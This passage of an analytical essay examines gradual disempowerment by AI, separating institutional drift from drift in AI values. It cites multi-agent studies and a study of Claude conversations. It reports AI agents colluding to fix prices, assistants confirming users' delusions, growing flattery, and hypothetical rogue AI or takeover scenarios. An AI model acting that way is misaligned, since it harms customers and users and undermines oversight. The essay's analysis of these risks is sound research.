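In these teams, all the agents shared a goal. Greenblatt and Duvenaud disagree about a different arrangement, in which everybody has a loyal AI representative and the representatives have to deal with one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested something like this in 77 scenarios where several users wanted things they couldn't all have. Either one agent, the coordinator, served all the users, or each user had their own agent.

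In one set of scenarios, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. The coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result, compared with 30 per cent for separate agents that could message one another and 7 per cent for separate agents that couldn't. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32, 12 and 2 per cent. As groups grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 per cent (about two or three agents) to 10 per cent (one or two).

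Separate agents also did worse on average when they booked clinic appointments, merged code before a deadline, and arranged group meals and trips. In the meal and trip scenarios, one user made a request, such as eating early because of medication, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did. The agent that placed the final order had almost always been sent the request, but it had the message in view only 47 to 67 per cent of the time. When the researchers reran failed scenarios and blocked orders until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured 73 per cent of the requests, compared with 46 per cent when they reran the scenarios without that change.

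This comparison changes more than whom each agent serves, because the coordinator also knows what every user wants and can act alone, while separate agents have to find out and agree. The failures may therefore come more from missed messages and poor coordination than from divided loyalties. Suitable rules could also reverse the result. When the researchers told every agent in the clinic to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from relatives, success with Opus 5 rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3.

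This gives some support to each side. Duvenaud can point out that loyal agents failed to solve shared problems that one agent handled better. Greenblatt can reply that a few sensible instructions fixed much of this. But someone had to write those instructions and have the authority to impose them. Paliskara and colleagues note that systems that arise on their own won't always have a team lead, and no one is in charge of all the agents in a market.

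*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows that the way AI agents are grouped can affect results independently of the agents themselves. Groups of nine agents had eight jobs to complete, and the researchers showed each agent a number. In one condition all nine saw the same number, and in the other they saw different ones. Across the whole experiment, agents in both conditions received the same set of prompts, and only their sorting into groups differed. Groups running on one model, Sol, completed 7.25 jobs on average when their numbers differed and 5.12 when they matched. The share of requests that went to one of the options, A, hardly changed, so an audit of the individual agents would have found almost nothing to explain the difference.

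Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives the clearest case of harm to people outside the group. Three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them the same, and each was told to maximise its own profit. Sellers in this position normally undercut one another until prices fall close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. Each agent served its owner well, but customers would have paid higher prices as a result. Human sellers also collude, and the experiment had no human group for comparison.

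### From a team to a society

These experiments support one premise of the institutional reading, that the same AI systems can produce worse results for people when the arrangement around them changes. The model already tended to stay within its assigned task, but an agent working alone on the whole program had no occasion to show it. This answers the possible objection that the values did change because a coder responsible for one part of the program has different instructions.

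The experiments provide much less evidence about whether societies will move towards the worse arrangements. They compare two organisations side by side, so they don't show one getting worse over time. The researchers chose goals that conflicted, and the patients and readers were entries in a dataset, whereas real patients have relatives who complain, and real hospitals have insurers and regulators. The researchers could also reorganise a team at will, because nobody was making money from the old version. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a society in which the people harmed by an arrangement can no longer force anyone to change it, and none of these studies includes people who could lose that power.

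### States that live on oil

Kulveit and colleagues compare governments that depend on AI profits to oil states. Oil states provide evidence about whole countries over many decades, and because oil has no goals, nothing resembling AI value drift can explain what happens to a country that sells it.

A government with plenty of oil money needs less tax from its citizens, and it can buy support and pay for police. *Politics of the resource curse*, by the political scientist Michael Ross, reviews research on how resource wealth affects democracy, the quality of government and violent conflict. Many studies have found that authoritarian countries with more oil are less likely to become democracies.

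Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argue that much of this research compares countries that differ in too many ways. Suppose one family has ruled a kingdom for 300 years when it discovers oil, while a neighbouring republic finds none. A comparison made 50 years later would link oil with monarchy, although the monarchy came first. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared each country with its own past, using data on natural resources going back to 1800. They found no sign that relying on oil or minerals weakened a country's democracy or kept it from completing a transition to democracy.

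Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in 2014 and found that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but that there has been a pronounced resource curse since about 1980. Foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, when governments gained the power to keep it. Only then did oil make governments less dependent on their citizens.

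A long dataset could hide such a change if the method assumes one constant effect throughout. The data cover 207 years, from 1800 to 2006, and only 27 of those are from 1980 onwards. If oil lowered a country's democracy score by 10 points in those 27 years and had no effect before, the average effect over the whole period would be about 1.3 points. This calculation exaggerates the dilution, because the later years include more countries and more oil producers, but the method could still miss a large recent effect.

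Andersen and Ross's explanation, if correct, suggests that wealth from AI would free a government from relying on its people only if the government could collect that wealth. If foreign companies owned most of a country's AI and paid little tax there, the government might still rely on its citizens for money, although it would have less to collect. If the government taxed or owned the AI, it would be in the position of an oil state after the 1970s.

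The comparison with oil states is weaker for established democracies. Evidence that oil helps dictators stay in power shows that citizens may fail to gain influence, which is different from losing influence they already have. Some studies test whether oil lowers a country's democracy score, and others test whether it makes the country less likely to be a democracy at all. A dictator who closes the last opposition newspaper lowers the score without ending a democracy. Oil states also still need their people's labour, but a government with advanced AI might not.

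### Labour's share of income

Nobody measures gradual disempowerment directly. A measure would have to track how much influence people have over the economy, culture and states, and whether they could regain influence they had lost. The best available records, such as those on pay, cover only parts of this.

Employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of US gross domestic income, which is the total income earned from production and in principle equals GDP.

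This figure can't be compared directly with the roughly 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues say had stayed remarkably stable for over a century, because theirs also counts an estimate of what self-employed people earn by working. The 10-point gap therefore doesn't show that workers lost 10 points. Suppose an economy has an income of 100. Employees receive 50, and the self-employed receive 12, of which 9 is pay for their work and 3 is a return on their shops and tools. Labour's share is 50 per cent if only employees' pay is counted and 59 per cent if the pay for self-employed work is added, although nobody's pay has changed. The employee measure also rises when a shopkeeper closes her shop and takes a job, even if she earns the same as before.

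Kulveit and colleagues would expect the employee share to fall early on, but a fall has other possible causes. Profits may have grown faster than pay without anyone losing a job to AI. If employees receive 51 out of 100 and a few AI companies then add 3 in new profits, the employees' share falls to 49.5 per cent even though they earn as much as before. The employee share also declined for long stretches before companies had any AI that could replace office workers.

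The pay figures could not distinguish between the two readings of gradual disempowerment either. A company that replaced its accountants with perfectly obedient AI would lower labour's share as much as one that replaced them with AI whose goals had changed. The result in the toy economy also depended on how much profit AI systems spend without a person deciding, which no official statistic measures.

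### A million and a half conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studies a more personal kind of disempowerment. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, also contributed to this study, which analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. It defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions go against their values. Claude models rated the conversations, so the researchers didn't have to read them.

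Researchers usually can't tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. The most common severe kind was reality distortion, as when Claude confirmed a user's belief that the government was plotting against them. It appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot that had 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of this kind. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software. In rare cases there were signs of actual harm. Some people sent their partners or relatives messages that Claude had written, then regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

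Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before, so the new models may have been worse for people, but the timing alone doesn't establish that.

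The data can't show whether the models or the users caused the rise in disempowering conversations, because both changed. Suppose 1 per cent of conversations with ordinary users are disempowering, and 10 per cent of those with distressed users. If the share of conversations with distressed users rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the overall rate rises from 1.9 to 3.7 per cent with no change in the model. A new model that nearly doubled the risk for every user would produce the same rise with no change in the users. Sharma and colleagues did find more signs of vulnerability over time, but users might have been in more distress or more willing to talk about it.

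The mix of topics had also shifted towards riskier ones, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the rates rose within those topics too. People's reasons for leaving ratings may also have changed. For example, 1,000 rated conversations might include 20 disempowering ones and 400 complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model stops making those mistakes and the users who complained stop leaving ratings, the same 20 conversations rise from 2 per cent of the total to 3.3 per cent. The rise was also gradual over several months, which suggests that new model releases were not the only cause.

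A company could separate these explanations by randomly assigning users to an old or a new model during the same month, so that any difference would come from the models. It could also keep one old model in service for years, so that any change in its rate would come from the users or the world they live in. Sharma and colleagues had neither kind of data, so their trend could mean that AI values changed between models or that people came to rely more heavily on the same AI.

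Users gave higher ratings to conversations with greater potential for disempowerment. This fits the worry that training AI on what users like could make it worse for them. But the ratings cover whole conversations and don't show how the same users would have rated a different answer.

Even a clear trend would not measure gradual disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues say that the scenario in Kulveit and colleagues' paper could occur with or without much situational disempowerment. They suggest the two could be connected because people who work with AI may outcompete people who don't, and if their work no longer expresses their values, much of the economy and culture won't either. But a voter who understands politics perfectly and votes exactly as she wishes is not situationally disempowered, even if her government no longer needs her and ignores the election result.

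## How the two kinds of drift get confused, and why it matters

When Sharma and colleagues found that disempowering conversations had become more common, they couldn't tell whether the models or the users had changed. Much of the discussion of gradual disempowerment is similarly unclear about what is drifting. About a year after the original gradual disempowerment paper came out, and after *The Economist* and *The Guardian* had run articles on the idea, its co-author David Krueger wrote in *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* that there was "still a lot of confusion about what it really is". He thinks this is partly because the paper both introduces a concept and argues that gradual disempowerment could happen and be catastrophic, and he says he mixes up the two himself.

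### Words that fit both readings

Some of the confusion comes from the paper's vocabulary. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" for both AI systems and societies, as their first footnote explains. The parallel is useful because an economy, like an AI system, can serve people well or badly. But a reader who knows the word only from AI safety may think a "misaligned economy" is one full of misaligned AI.

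The word "system" causes similar confusion. In the six core claims it usually means the economy, a culture or a state, but one sentence in the claim about bad rewards uses it for both those and AI. In the claim about reliance on human labour, "these systems" might "drift further from providing what humans want". A reader who saw that sentence on its own could easily take it for a forecast about AI.

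A phrase in the introduction is harder to interpret. It describes AI advancing and spreading without necessarily any "acute jumps in capabilities or apparent alignment". This could mean that AI systems go on behaving well, that their alignment worsens slowly, or that they only ever seemed aligned. The first reading fits the argument best, since the paper says elsewhere that societies can drift while every AI system follows its local goals. But the phrase excludes only sudden change, so it can also be read as allowing slow drift in AI values.

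Even the name invites a mistake. "Disempowerment" describes something that happens to people without identifying who does it, and AI is the obvious suspect.

The two kinds of drift are harder to tell apart in AI products because a model and its successor usually share a name and a web page. Suppose an airline's chat assistant used to offer refunds and now offers vouchers. The airline may have installed a new model, rewritten the assistant's instructions, or let it learn from months of complaints, and passengers would see the same chat window in each case. Only a change learned from the complaints would be AI value drift in the strict sense. If the airline became stingier because customers had nowhere else to go, the switch to vouchers reflects an institutional change.

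### The story readers already know

People who came to this subject through Paul Christiano's two stories already had a slow catastrophe in mind, and both stories involve misaligned AI. Kulveit's essay *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* is about thoughtful people who take other AI risks seriously but avoid engaging with gradual disempowerment by treating it as something familiar.

In what Kulveit calls the shell game, people always place the hard part of the problem somewhere else. When asked how people will keep their economic power, they answer that the state will redistribute the money. When asked what will keep the state friendly, they appeal to some other system that is supposed to be working. In the flinch, a writer comes close to the conclusion and then changes the subject. Others leave the problem to future AI. Kulveit's evidence is his own conversations, and he is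 a party to the dispute, so some of the people he describes may simply disagree with him. Davidson and Greenblatt, for example, address the argument directly and still reject much of it.

The economist Tyler Cowen gives a clearer example of replying to a different argument from the one made. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he called the paper "one of the smarter arguments I have seen" and reprinted its abstract, which mentions no plot by AI systems. He also recognized that the paper's concern was not a few rich people owning all the AI. But his main reply was about collusion. He wrote that a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against them, but that societies hardly ever unite that way except against extreme criminals. He also thought AI systems in China and America were unlikely to collude much with each other.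 He found no "real argument that a critical mass of the AIs are going to collude" against people, so he expected checks and balances to last.

This would be a good reply to someone who feared an AI conspiracy, but in the paper, firms replace their staff because rival firms do, and no AI has to cooperate with any other. The competition Cowen counts on for protection drives the process. He also raises two points that do bear on the paper, asking when humans were ever in control and why cheap copies of models wouldn't leave ownership widely spread.

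Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, answered Cowen in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He wrote that the scenario does not require AI systems to be misaligned, disobey or misunderstand their instructions, revolt, or collude. He credits a commenter with noticing that the word "collusion" doesn't appear in the paper.

Yet Mowshowitz's opening sentence describes the disempowerment of humanity "by AIs", after which "AIs control the future". He means that people hand over decisions until nobody supervises those decisions. He proposes adding a seventh core claim, that AI systems will increasingly run without a human owner in practical control because owners who allow this outcompete those who don't. An AI told to make as much money as possible can keep that goal after its owner stops watching, so that only the supervision changes. A reader who remembers only "AIs control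 the future" will probably assume the AIs wanted control.

### Headlines and summaries

The same confusion appears in journalism, mostly in headlines. Landymore's *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (2026), published on the technology site Futurism, retells the CBS News story about gradual disempowerment. The article corrects the impression its headline gives by quoting the paper's statement that the process needs no deliberate scheme or power grab by AI systems. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) also has a title that suggests a takeover, but the researcher it profiles, Benjamin Boudreaux, is asking what happens if people off-load their decisions to machines and how they would notice.

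CBS News itself does better at keeping the two kinds of drift apart. Its headline describes the scenario as possibly the hardest to stop, its summary quotes a researcher who considers it "a civilization-scale problem", and the video it later attached to the story presents a different threat from the usual one. Jay Chooi, who runs a company that evaluates robots in the workplace, told CBS that solving the problem would take effort from the whole of society. None of this implies that AI systems change their goals or turn on anyone.

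Landymore's examples point to another kind of change, a decline in people's skills, which can happen while AI values and institutions both stay the same. They include students who let AI do their thinking and people who get stranded on a mountain after following an AI's plan for a hike. Krueger includes this decline on his list and notes that the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls it the "WALL-E" problem, but he doesn't see how it necessarily leads to total disempowerment. The connection is plausible, because people who can no longer judge a plan are less able to object to it. But a town's institutions could also ignore residents who have kept their skills.

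Several accounts get the main distinction right:

- BlueDot Impact's *Gradual disempowerment summary*, written for beginners, opens in a pleasant 2040 where "Terminator has not taken over the world" and the reader finds they have no power to do anything.
- Wiblin, introducing his interview with Duvenaud, makes clear that the AI systems may be faithful to the people operating them.
- The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, on an article Duvenaud wrote for *The Guardian*, separates rogue takeovers from people being "quietly outcompeted".
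- *Human empowerment in an AI society* names the economy, the state and culture as the things that drift.

These examples show that some readers confuse the two kinds of drift, including an economist who had the abstract in front of him. They don't show how common the confusion is, and nobody has surveyed readers to find out.

### The opposite mistake

Once people accept that the gradual disempowerment argument doesn't require AI to be misaligned, they may conclude that AI values don't matter. This usually shows in what they emphasize. A commenter on Krueger's list expects the AI race to be fast whatever anyone does, so they judge each measure by whether it spreads or concentrates AI power. By that test, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and the theft of model weights "aren't bad", but aligning AI more securely to the interests of the rich and powerful is bad.

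The commenter's worry about powerful people is reasonable, since history has plenty of examples. But someone who applied the test strictly would never ask how the AI they were spreading tended to behave. If ten thousand people each ran a copy of the customer service agent that learned to give unreasonable refunds, every copy would have the same fault, even though power was widely distributed.

Krueger thinks gradual disempowerment is entirely compatible with a rogue AI. He thinks one of the most likely outcomes includes both, with competition pushing people to hand over power and ignore warnings until a rogue AI emerges. Another commenter imagined a rogue AI choosing gradual disempowerment itself to avoid risking a confrontation. Mowshowitz thinks people must first solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse, which he calls Phase 1, and then stay in control of a world full of more capable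 AI, which he calls Phase 2. He warns that an argument about Phase 2 is not a reason to assume Phase 1 will go well.

### What to measure

The choice of reading determines what would count as a warning. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much AI spends without supervision. The last is close to the undirected share in the toy economy. For states, they suggest looking at AI's role in making law and policy, and at whether democratic procedures still affect the outcome.

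None of these figures would show a change in AI values. Detecting one requires giving each new model the same tests as its predecessor, and repeating the tests on any agent that keeps a memory while it works.

| | If institutions are drifting | If AI values are drifting |
|---|---|---|
| What to track | Decisions and spending that no person reviews; whether votes and complaints still change anything | The behaviour of each model version, and of each long-running agent, on the same tests |
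| What would be a warning | People can no longer get a decision reversed | The same test produces worse behaviour than before |
| Main safeguards | Taxes on AI revenue, human oversight, AI delegates, reform of institutions | Audits, retraining, restoring an earlier version, clearing an agent's memory |
| Who has to act | Legislators, voters, owners | Developers and the organisations that deploy AI |

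An invented example shows how to separate the effect of a new model from other changes. A city council uses AI to decide 1,000 planning applications a year. It refuses 200 in one year and 300 in the next, after the developer replaces the model. The council then runs 500 old applications through both versions under the old rules. The old model refuses 100 (20 per cent) and the new one 115 (23 per cent). The new model therefore accounts for roughly 3 of the 10 percentage points by which the refusal rate rose, and new rules or different applications account for the rest.

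Neither figure shows whether a refused applicant can still get a person to reconsider. Suppose council staff reopened 40 of the 200 refusals in the first year and 6 of the 300 in the next. The share reopened would have fallen from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. If the council had tested only the model, it would have found a modest change in AI behaviour and missed the loss of influence.

Mowshowitz asks what anyone would do after detecting a problem. He is right that measuring is useful only if somebody can still act on the result, which is a reason to start measuring before the council has dismissed its planners.

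### What to do

Kulveit and colleagues propose both limiting AI's influence and strengthening people's. The limits include a progressive tax on AI-generated revenue, with the money going to people, and rules that require human oversight of key decisions and restrict AI ownership of assets. They also hope for cultural norms against AI that is too autonomous. To strengthen human influence, they suggest faster and more representative democratic processes, AI output that people can understand, forecasting tools, and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests while remaining competitive.

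Mowshowitz supports trying most of this but expects little of it to hold. He asks how a tax office would tell AI income from human income if people increasingly act on AI instructions. An AI barred from owning assets could pay a person to hold them. Human overseers who can't follow a decision, and who expect to lose their jobs if they slow things down, won't provide much oversight. Norms apply only to people, and the rewards for breaking them are large. All of these objections would apply even if AI were perfectly obedient, so better model training would not answer them.

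A different label for the same problem can also lead to a different remedy. Krueger compares AI to a button that pays $1,000,000 per press and carries a 1 per cent chance of destroying the world each time. After 70 presses, the chance that the world survives is about even:

0.99^70 ≈ 0.49

A commenter observed that if AI systems were pressing such buttons, we would call it a safety problem and try to take away their power. The commenter prefers the term "human safety problems", which suggests finding out why people behave dangerously and making them safer. "Gradual disempowerment" suggests keeping people in charge, which is not enough if people are the ones pressing the button.

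### A remedy that leaves the other drift alone

*The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) argues that people could lose power for good even if they can turn the AI off. This challenges the claim, made by a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Mowshowitz's essay, that corrigibility, meaning that an AI accepts correction, would deal with gradual disempowerment. The claim is attractive because people who can always correct an AI can presumably take back any decision they regret.

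In the planning office example, the council can switch off its AI at any time, and the AI won't resist. But the planners left years ago, the case files are organized for the AI alone, and builders will move to the next city if permits stop for six months. Switching off the AI would work if the danger were that its values had changed, but it wouldn't bring back the planners the council needs to replace it.

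Likewise, a remedy for institutional drift need not fix drift in AI values. A tax on AI profits could fund a generous income for every citizen without stopping a chatbot from growing more flattering with each release.

### A remedy that makes the other drift worse

Better-behaved AI can speed up institutional drift, because organisations give more work to systems they trust. Skorburg argues a version of this in *Will AI Harm Us?* (2026). He says AI agents are, for now, far more capable than they are reliable, which protects people from a sudden takeover. Making them reliable will mostly mean redesigning human work around AI, and he fears this "re-building, not a rebellion". His example of reliability is the driverless taxi company Waymo, which started in fenced-off suburbs of Phoenix with new roads and predictable sunshine. Its cars have since driven over 270 million miles without a human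 driver, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads.

That is a large benefit, and nobody should want less reliable cars in order to preserve driving jobs. The cost is in the incentive. Suppose a company pays a person 100 to handle a case, including the cost of their mistakes. An AI costs 10, but in 1 case in 50 it acts against the customer, and putting this right costs 10,000. The expected cost is:

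10 + 10,000/50 = 210

So the company keeps its staff. Developers then retrain the model and cut such failures to 1 in 200:

10 + 10,000/200 = 60

Now the company replaces all its workers with the AI. The AI is four times less likely to betray a customer, but the workers have lost the bargaining power that came from being needed. If they had no other leverage over the company, repairing the AI's values has made the institutional problem worse.

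Keeping an AI's values fixed can also do harm, as in Sahoo's account of value lock-in, and an auditor who checked only for drift would find no problem with such an AI. *Human empowerment in an AI society* adds that any preferences a developer installs will probably be a lossy compression of what people, or more realistically the developer, value, so an AI that never changed would preserve the losses.

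An institutional remedy can also make AI value drift more likely. An AI delegate that represents one person for decades needs a long memory of what that person wants, and in several experiments agents picked up distorted preferences through long memories. Kulveit and colleagues ask for delegates that represent people "with high fidelity", but a delegate that is faithful when it starts work may not stay so. Someone would have to keep auditing millions of delegates, each with a different history.

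Mowshowitz considers first aligning an AI that is smarter than people, then asking it how to prevent gradual disempowerment. He thinks this is much safer than asking a shakily aligned AI to solve alignment, and would accept it as a fallback, though not as the main plan. He sees a risk that people may take irreversible steps while they wait, such as making very capable AI available to everyone, which would leave the aligned AI with fewer options to recommend. Kulveit counts leaving the problem to future AI among the ways people avoid it.
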